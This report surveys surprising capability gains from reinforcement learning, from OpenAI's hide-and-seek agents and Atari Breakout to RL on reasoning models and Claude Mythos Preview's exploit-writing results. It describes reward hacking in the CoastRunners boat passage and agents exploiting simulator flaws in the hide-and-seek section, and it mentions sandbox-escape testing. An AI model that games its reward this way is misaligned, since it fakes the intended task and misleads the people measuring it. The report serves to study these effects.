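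The agents had no human games to copy and learned entirely by self-play. They all shared one policy network with the same parameters, but each acted only on what it could observe from its own position. The training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of policy gradient that limits how far one round of updates can change the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be the action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the average action in that situation. PPO maximises the average of

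min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where clip replaces any ρ below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearer limit. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, the formula gives no further reason to raise its probability until the next round.

### Six strategies, two of them unexpected

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts out of boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
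| Climbing into forts with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the area | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes as well | Hiders | After box surfing |

The counts come from the paper and are approximate. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the default model took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to learn to lock the ramps away. Press accounts differ slightly. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that box surfing emerged after almost 390 million games and the final strategy after 458 million.

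To surf, a seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box, rides it to the hiders' fort and jumps in. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves in any direction even when they are not on the ground.

Baker and colleagues write that they had believed ramp defence would be the last stage, and that the two later strategies surprised them. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four did not surprise the team. When OpenAI announced the work, it said it had not known that its environment supported some of the strategies. These accounts are recollections rather than forecasts recorded in advance, but they describe a specific belief that proved wrong.

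Researchers can expect a fast gain and be surprised by one that comes after a long period in which nothing new seems to happen. Ramp defence followed ramp use within about 10 million games, a tenth of the training up to that point, and did not surprise the researchers. Box surfing took another 270 million games, more than twice as many as all the training before it, and by then the researchers suspected that the run had finished.

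The same team was surprised again by a variant of the game in which seekers earned points by collecting 50 pellets of food and hiders lost the same number of points. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. The hiders never did this, and instead learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move, and to wall them in with long boxes. Even someone who had foreseen this trap could easily have been wrong about when it would appear, because the timing depended on a small penalty for hiders who stood near the outer wall. The trap took about 70 billion samples of play to appear when the penalty applied only after the preparation period, half as many when there was no penalty, and twice as many when the penalty applied for the whole game.

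### Where the new tasks came from

A ramp is of little use to a seeker while the hiders are in the open. Once the hiders have learned to build forts, getting over the wall earns a seeker points it could not earn otherwise, so climbing becomes worth learning. The hiders then benefit from putting the ramps out of reach. Each team's progress changes the other team's problem, so training comes to include tasks that no person wrote. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum.

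As in Go, evenly matched opponents give the agents early successes, but an agent still has to find each new strategy by chance before training can reinforce it. Hiders already knew how to drag and lock boxes, which may be why they learned to do the same with ramps so quickly. Box surfing needs a longer series of correct actions, most of which earn no reward by themselves, so the earlier models of sparse reward predict a long delay before agents learn it.

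The game's score does not reliably measure this progress, because one team's gain is the other's loss and both can improve while the score stays the same. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often had too little time to lock them all. The researchers therefore also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Fort building showed up clearly in these measures, but box surfing increased box movement only slightly. So the evidence that box surfing was new and unexpected is stronger than the evidence that it spread abruptly.

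Competition does not keep producing new tasks forever. In rock-paper-scissors, no amount of self-play will make an agent do better than chance against an opponent who chooses at random. Baker and colleagues thought their environment was unlikely to produce more than the six strategies.

### What the strategies depended on

To test whether competition was necessary, the researchers trained other agents with an exploration bonus instead of the hide-and-seek reward. The bonus was 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had been in that situation, so a first visit earned 0.1 and a hundredth visit 0.01. When the researchers defined a situation only by where the boxes were, the agent moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When they included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agent moved boxes much less. A more sophisticated bonus designed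 for complex observations did only slightly better.

OpenAI describes the agents trained with a curiosity bonus as moving objects around without apparent direction, while the competing agents built shelters. This is good evidence that curiosity alone did not lead to the same strategies. However, the curiosity-trained agents had no reason to build shelters because they had no opponents to hide from, and the amount of movement is a rough measure of skill.

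Whether the agents reached ramp defence also depended on the amount of data in each update. By default, an update used 64,000 short chunks of play. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach ramp defence, but with 16,000 or 8,000 they never reached it in the games allotted. A team with a smaller budget could have run the same game with the same reward and concluded that ramp use was the most advanced strategy agents could learn in it.

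Two other design choices had similar effects. During training, PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The researchers normally let the critic see the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When they restricted it to what the agents could see, agents trained on the same compute budget never progressed beyond using ramps. The variety of arenas also mattered. With random walls, even one-against-one games produced all six strategies. Without walls, games with teams of one to three produced four, and one-against-one games produced only two. In some of these one-against-one games, the hiders ran away and used boxes as portable shields.

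### How far the skills carried over

The researchers tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned something general about handling objects or only how to win this game. They trained the agents further on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents first trained with the exploration bonus.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the bonus-trained agents and agents that started from scratch on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the bonus-trained agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall. Building a shelter around a cylinder resembles what hiders do in every game, yet the hide-and-seek agents learned this task a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended no better.

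Comparing checkpoints from the six stages gave a similar result. The agent from the last stage did 20% better than the one from the first at locking a box and returning. But on the building tasks, later agents had no consistent advantage over the first-stage agent, which had not yet learned to use tools. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills had become entangled with the rest of the network and were hard to reuse. The agents could handle hide-and-seek games with a few more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had trained on. The jumps therefore made the agents better at hide-and-seek, but there was little sign of a broader ability to build things or use tools.

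### Breakout: new to whom?

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks and scores points for each brick hit. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned this and 48 other Atari games from the screen image and the score, with a separate network for each game. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), report that DQN learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball bounced around and destroyed many bricks.

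DQN learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and usually chooses the action with the highest value. Training moves each value towards

r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A large reward therefore raises the value of the move just before it, then the move before that, and so on. In one game that the team plotted, the agent's predicted value was about 17 while it cleared the lowest bricks, about 21 when it was about to break through, and above 23 once the ball was behind the wall.

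*Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games* (Jacobson, 2015) reports that the research team had not thought of tunnelling. Two of its members, Kumaran and Hassabis, gave it as an example of "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" in *From Pixels to Actions* (2015). The strategy was apparently new to some of the agent's designers, but the people who made the game already knew it. Atari's manual for the arcade version explains that players earn many points by opening a gap in the wall and hitting the ball through it, which it calls a "breakout", so anyone who had read the manual could have forecast the strategy.

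Evidence on how sudden the gain was is thin. Scientific American's *AI Software Teaches Itself Video Games* describes a demonstration in which the agent often returned the ball after one hour of training, played better than most people after two, and had discovered tunnelling after four. The magazine adds that tunnelling took it far beyond any human. That cannot be right if the home version's maximum score is 864, as Atari states, because *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists the human record as 864. DeepMind compared its agent with a professional tester who had practised each game for only about two hours. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) argues that this comparison is misleading, because the best human scores on most games are far higher than the tester's.

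Researchers have also questioned what such agents understand about tunnels. *ToyBox* (2018) gave trained Breakout agents boards with a tunnel complete except for one brick. The agents kept sending the ball to the same places wherever the tunnel was, whereas an agent that knew how to exploit tunnels should have finished each one quickly. One agent trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side, and one trained for 50 million favoured the middle. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined maps of which parts of the screen most influenced an agent's choices. The maps highlighted the tunnel, but the highlighting did not follow when researchers moved the tunnel sideways.

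By contrast, *Graying the black box* (2016) found that a DQN agent had a distinct routine of carving a tunnel on the left and then keeping the ball above the bricks. Once it started a tunnel, it kept going until it was through. These results are compatible, since an agent can reliably dig in one place without being able to use a tunnel wherever it finds one. The habit is still a new capability, but a narrower one than "discovered tunnelling" suggests.

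### The boat that did not finish the race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

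The agent's score was no evidence that it could race at all, though a researcher who saw only the benchmark might have concluded that it raced better than people. This is reward hacking, and the agent's new skill was steering a well-timed circle. That may have been an unanticipated gain, but not in the ability the benchmark was supposed to measure. In its account, OpenAI does not say how quickly the agent learned to circle.

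The result was also predictable in principle. Google DeepMind (2020) explains that rewarding the boat for hitting targets along the way made going in circles the best policy. Suppose a boat racing normally hits 40 targets in 100 seconds, while one circling the lagoon hits three every 6.25 seconds. The circling boat would hit 48 in the same time, 20% more. A designer looking for such loops could have found this one without training an agent. OpenAI suggests that an agent trained on human demonstrations would have finished the race, because nearly all human players try to.

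### From small worlds to larger systems

Box surfing depended on a flaw in the simulation. A real robot standing on a box could not pull the box along with nothing else to push against. The hide-and-seek agents also found other flaws. Some hiders fled the arena behind boxes, and Benson (2019), in the online magazine Inverse, reports that agents got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. By the time box surfing appeared, the agents had played about 91 billion steps, far more than any person could have checked by hand. The trap in the food game and the tunnel in Breakout, however, used the rules as the designers had written them, so a flawless simulator would not have prevented them.

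Experts disagreed about how much hide-and-seek showed. Quanta Magazine quotes Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the AI company Nnaisense, who asked whether the result was surprising after RL agents had mastered the complex video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart said it was unclear whether such projects aim to train agents for one niche or to match how people and animals solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The weak transfer results support his caution.

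These cases show that unanticipated strategies can arise from a simple reward and a great deal of practice. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to publish surprising behavior than a run in which the agent did what everyone expected. Larger systems share some of the methods. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its latest Gemini models use techniques it pioneered with its game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. But the hide-and-seek agents learned everything they could do from reward in their arena, whereas an ability that appears in a language model during RL may date from pretraining.

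## Reasoning models: new ability or ability already present

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by RL without prior fine-tuning, could solve hard mathematics problems. Many researchers took this as evidence that RL gives language models new reasoning abilities. Others soon argued that the base model already had those abilities and that RL had only made it use them more reliably.

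### How far DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that fixed rules computed both rewards in this training. One reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the other on whether the model had enclosed its reasoning in a pair of markers before answering. Neither depended on the quality of the reasoning.

The best-known result comes from AIME 2024, a test of 30 problems. According to the DeepSeek-AI team's paper in *Nature*, the success rate with one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL, or from fewer than 5 problems to more than 23. DeepSeek-R1, which had further training stages under human supervision, scored 79.8% according to Nature Asia, so those stages added little on this test.

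The gain was very large, but the average score did not jump. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* describes performance as improving continuously throughout training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the model's answers grew longer as it trained. The model may still have learned individual problems abruptly, but only its success rate on each problem at a series of checkpoints could show that. It's also hard to say how unexpected the gain was. The team's decision to skip fine-tuning shows that they hoped RL would achieve a good deal without it, but not how large a gain they expected.

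*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the growth in answer length to the way GRPO scales its updates, though many people interpreted the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to think harder. GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. If a wrong answer gets a score of −0.6, each token receives a push of −0.0006 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00006 when it has 10,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the model reasoned as well as before.

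### What the "aha moment" was

The DeepSeek-AI team also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to stop and reconsider what it had written. As training went on, it used phrases such as "wait" more often, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. If RL had produced this behaviour from scratch, it would be a good candidate for a new capability.

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. Some of its answers already contained "Aha" and "wait", and one included a comment about overthinking and then started again. This kind of reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's answers, but the answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

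Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many openly released models. They examined 18 RL runs whose base models hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One of these models went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens.

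The word "wait" usually came from training data. OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released every stage of its training, wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, which included records of other models' reasoning. RL then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. R1-Zero seems to fit this pattern, because its base model already used the word and RL made it more frequent. DeepSeek's base model may have learned it from other reasoning models. Science News reports that the company's researchers acknowledged that their pretraining data could have included text written by OpenAI's or other developers' models.

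Kou and colleagues also tested whether models used the habit in response to errors. They gave models partial solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded how often the model wrote "wait" or a similar phrase soon afterwards. After RL, OLMo-3 did so after more of the errors, but also more often when the solution was correct. So the "aha moment" was mostly an existing habit becoming more common. The habit is also a poor guide to whether a model's mathematical ability is new, because some runs improved without the word.

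### Comparing models over many attempts

A more direct test is to give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, programming and problems involving images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. They made 128 attempts per problem on the easier benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 contests.

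The RL-trained models did better when each model had only one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark of scientific and mathematical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The researchers also ran RL themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 training problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and 821 test problems.

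| RL steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on the test problems, while pass@256 fell by about 5 points. Most of the useful learning happened early. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. Most of the drop in pass@256 also came in this period.

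The lists of solved problems show the same narrowing. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of which the base model had solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had not added any new ways of reasoning. In their view, the base model's habits produce some correct answers for RL to reinforce, but they also limit RL, because the model tries only the kinds of solution it already tends to write.

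Other RL algorithms gave similar results, so the choice of GRPO does not explain the pattern. A lack of variety in the trained model's answers explains at most part of it. When the researchers raised the temperature until the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's, it still fell behind the base model at large k.

In Yue and colleagues' tests, distillation, unlike RL, extended the range of problems a model could solve. A model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts. But R1 had itself gone through RL, starting from a base model with 685 billion parameters, far larger than any model they tested. Their evidence is strong for models of up to 32 billion parameters after fairly short RL runs, but it does not show whether R1-Zero could solve problems that DeepSeek-V3-Base could not.

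### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, a model might improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
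|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer written in the requested format | 13.8 |

When rewards were assigned by coin toss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost three-quarters as much as it did with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data, the model gained at most 4.5 points from any of the flawed rewards and clearly more from correct ones.

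With random rewards, good and bad answers are equally likely to score well, so their effects on the model should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues think clipping prevents this. GRPO, like PPO, uses clipping to limit changes in a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, the upper bound for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which it can't reach, so clipping never stops its probability from rising. But clipping does stop the probability from being pushed down further once it falls to 0.72. Over many random updates, the tokens the model already preferred become more likely.

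In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of these preferred behaviours was writing its reasoning as Python code, which it couldn't run. It did this in 65% of its answers before RL and in more than 90% afterwards, even with the flawed rewards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. At those rates, the increase in code use would have raised overall accuracy by only about 8 points. The rest of the gain must have come from higher accuracy within at least one of the two groups, or from some other change.

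The prompt format may explain some of the rest. Liu and colleagues tested the same model on MATH-500 without training it further. It scored 0% with DeepSeek's prompt format, 50.6% with Qwen's own, and 69.0% when they gave it only the question. Random-reward training took it to 70.8%, so removing the format achieved nearly as much as 300 steps of RL, although the two teams' test conditions were not identical. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat prompting the untrained model with a few solved examples, which requires no further training, before researchers credit it with better reasoning.

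Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model into recalling stored answers. Consistent with this, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen on newly generated calculations, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved it steadily, and it eventually outperformed the starting model given 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains or none.

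But memorisation can't explain all the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated arithmetic problems, and some of their random-reward runs improved greatly. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained both on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times.

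When the recorded answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. The later model's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of its average gain, so the other 15 runs barely improved on average. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the later model gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Because the two models received identical answers and rewards, the difference must come from what they had learned before RL.

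In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens and coin tosses, so in the successful runs RL must have brought out something the model already had.

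Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that stronger models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, and cites work that found the effect of clipping too small to carry a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Whichever explanation is right, these experiments are strong evidence that a score can rise by 20 points or more without the reward teaching the model anything about the subject. They provide much less evidence about how much correct rewards can improve a model.

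### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k also has a weakness in mathematics, because a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and this becomes likely with enough attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. The paper compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made by training that base model with RL. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times.

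When only the answers were scored, the base model caught up with the RL-trained model as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was also scored, the RL-trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the base model's training data. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could solve nearly every problem with correct reasoning given enough attempts, so RL could add little. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement, perhaps because many of the questions were about physics and the training had covered only mathematics.

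Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and wrong reasoning 10% of the time, and that only one attempt in ten reasons correctly. The average reward is then 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.38, and half of the right answers come from wrong reasoning. GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average, so attempts with correct reasoning still score about +1.9 on average, and those with wrong reasoning about −0.2. Wen and colleagues prove that as long as correct reasoning is more likely to give the right answer, GRPO's average update makes correct reasoning more common.

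This pressure fades once the answers are nearly always right, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward provides no training signal. After 400 steps of a similar run, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but on a typical question only about 70% of those correct answers had correct reasoning. Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, raised a related concern with Science News. An answer that reaches the right result after several dead ends earns the same reward as one that goes straight there, so we can learn little about the process from a correct answer.

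The main weakness of this reply is its reliance on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked by hand the cases in which a model had a few right answers but no reasoning that the judge accepted, and they agreed with the errors it had found. But nobody checked most of its verdicts. Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges of how often a model revises its work can reverse the trend that human readers see, and a judge of correctness may also miss some kinds of error.

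Yue and colleagues had also read some of the reasoning. Among the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model had solved, they found at least one properly reasoned solution for five of the six they could classify. The base model's successes were therefore not all guesses, but six problems are too few to show how much guessing inflates its score across a whole test.

Programming offers a cleaner comparison, because a program that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B outperformed its starting model on most versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, even with up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with DeepCoder-14B on the same benchmark. Both starting models came from DeepSeek's distillation, so the details of the RL training probably explain the different results.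 The claim that RL never widens the range of problems a model can solve is too strong, at least for programming.

### From no successes to nearly all

The clearest example of a jump comes from an experiment designed to settle this question. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that a model failed to solve in every attempt, then used RL to try to teach the model to solve them.

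They based the problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours and reject all others. They used 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

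The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is small and had already learned to follow instructions. It solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 at 95% confidence.

Ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as expected when no group of attempts gives a learning signal. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of attempts passed every test. At that point they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward.

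For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve all the test puzzles. Each step used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.01% would have produced only about one success every 13 steps. The success rate may have been rising throughout the plateau, as the one-skill model of sparse reward predicts, but the rise would have been almost invisible on an ordinary graph. The average jumped instead of rising smoothly because a single strategy solves the whole family of puzzles.

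Similar jumps occurred with a 14-billion-parameter model from another developer and with two other kinds of problem. On one of these, performance collapsed when training continued. Reusing earlier successful answers shortened the plateau but made the rise slower. Showing the model which tests it had failed also shortened the plateau but made training less stable.

Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model passed slightly more test cases but never solved a whole puzzle. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles required similar skills. The model mastered the original family after first practising recognising patterns of colours, but not after practising about equally difficult puzzles that treat colours as digits of a number.

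Sun and colleagues used a different task to test how far such skills carry over. The model had to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving shapes. They trained it on 6,000 easy problems of six kinds. The success rate stayed near zero for about 200 steps, then jumped to about 70%.

| Type of test problem | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
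| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two trained skills in one problem | 60–70% |
| Special cases that need a different approach | Near zero |

Before RL, the model had solved almost none of the problems that combined two skills. Its success on them after RL shows that it had not just memorised solutions to its training problems. The researchers suggest that programming makes such combinations easy, because a program can often handle two effects by joining two pieces of code. The model seems to have learned nothing that helped with the special cases, such as balls that repeat the same path forever.

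The Manufactoria result is good evidence that RL can produce an ability the model effectively lacked. However, the designers first had to choose a kind of partial credit that led towards full solutions, because trial and error on an all-or-nothing reward was not enough.

### Present in principle, absent in use

A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so it could in principle write any program or proof, including one far beyond its ability. Yue and colleagues accept this, noting that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. They therefore limit their claim to a practical number of attempts, and whether an ability counts as new or already present then depends on how many attempts one allows.

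A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has about a 0.1% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so Yue and colleagues' test would almost certainly count the problem as unsolved. The model would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 10,000 tokens each, that is nearly 7 billion tokens, and someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, one researcher can say that the model became more reliable at something it could already do, and another can describe the same change as gaining a new ability.

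A model might solve a ten-step problem only about once in a million attempts because it gets each step right a quarter of the time (0.25¹⁰). If RL raised the success rate on each step to 95%, the model would solve the whole problem about 60% of the time. Every step was within its ability before training, and RL only made each one about four times as reliable, but that made the model usable for a problem it couldn't practically solve before. Defining ability as what a system can do when it tries therefore requires a realistic limit on the number of attempts. With that limit, some RL gains are new abilities, while others, such as those from random rewards, are mostly elicitation of existing ones.

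Mao and colleagues offer a way to measure cases that fall between a new ability and one already present. They define a checkpoint's reachability as the highest average score that any permitted training method could achieve from it within a fixed budget. Their results suggest that OLMo-2 developed in three stages. Early in pretraining, RL barely helped, even with correct rewards. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked, but random ones still helped little. Once midtraining began, even random rewards sometimes produced large gains.

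A model's current score does not show which stage it has reached. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before RL. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. This result comes from one small model family and one kind of problem, and best runs exaggerate what a developer should expect. Still, a designer who knew only the starting scores would have had no reason to forecast a larger gain for one than for the other.

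## Two cases in language-model agents: Claude Mythos Preview and ROME

Researchers could test what RL had added to the reasoning models because they had checkpoints from before and after it. Few developers of large agents release the earlier checkpoints, so outsiders usually have to judge a jump from finished models, published scores and the developer's account. Outsiders have many measurements of the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but know little about its training. They have a vivid account of what happened during RL for ROME, an agent model from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, but no measurement of the ability involved.

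### From rare exploits to routine ones

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public because of the model's skill at computer security. The company gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive use only, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Epoch AI warns against confusing two parts of security skill: finding a program flaw that an attacker could use, and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack.

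Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding software flaws and poor at exploiting them. It found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser within two weeks, but when Anthropic asked it to exploit them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the number of attempts as 250, so the success rate was 72%.

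Other tests support the same conclusion. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two newer benchmarks of known flaws. ExploitGym has 898 in widely used software, and ExploitBench has 41, all in the engine that runs web pages' scripts in Google Chrome. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes another test, The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

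| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full control gained, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| The Last Ones: whole attacks completed, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

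The Firefox result is mostly a gain in reliability. Opus 4.6's attempts cost about $4,000 in total, so it could already produce an exploit for roughly $2,000. Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than older models. Altogether it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

ExploitBench gives better evidence of a new ability. The researchers gave models three attempts at each flaw in each of two harnesses, a plain one and one that also reminded the model of its remaining budget. No model other than Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in these runs. For a model that made all 246 attempts, that means an average success rate below about 1.2% at 95% confidence. One other model on the leaderboard gained full control with two of the flaws using its developer's own harness, so a better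 harness might close part of the gap. Still, Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that earlier models could not exploit in any practical number of attempts.

The ability had clear limits. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic also reports that, in tests by outside testers, the model found no new way out of a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) with correct settings and up-to-date software.

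### Two checkpoints with one name

Testers received two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, an early one from inside Anthropic and a much stronger one that Glasswing's partners got in April 2026. The early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at security. Some people argued that spring that Mythos Preview was no better at security than GPT-5.5, and according to Epoch AI, many of them were right about the version they had in mind. The first comparisons also relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly mastered, which left little room to measure a difference.

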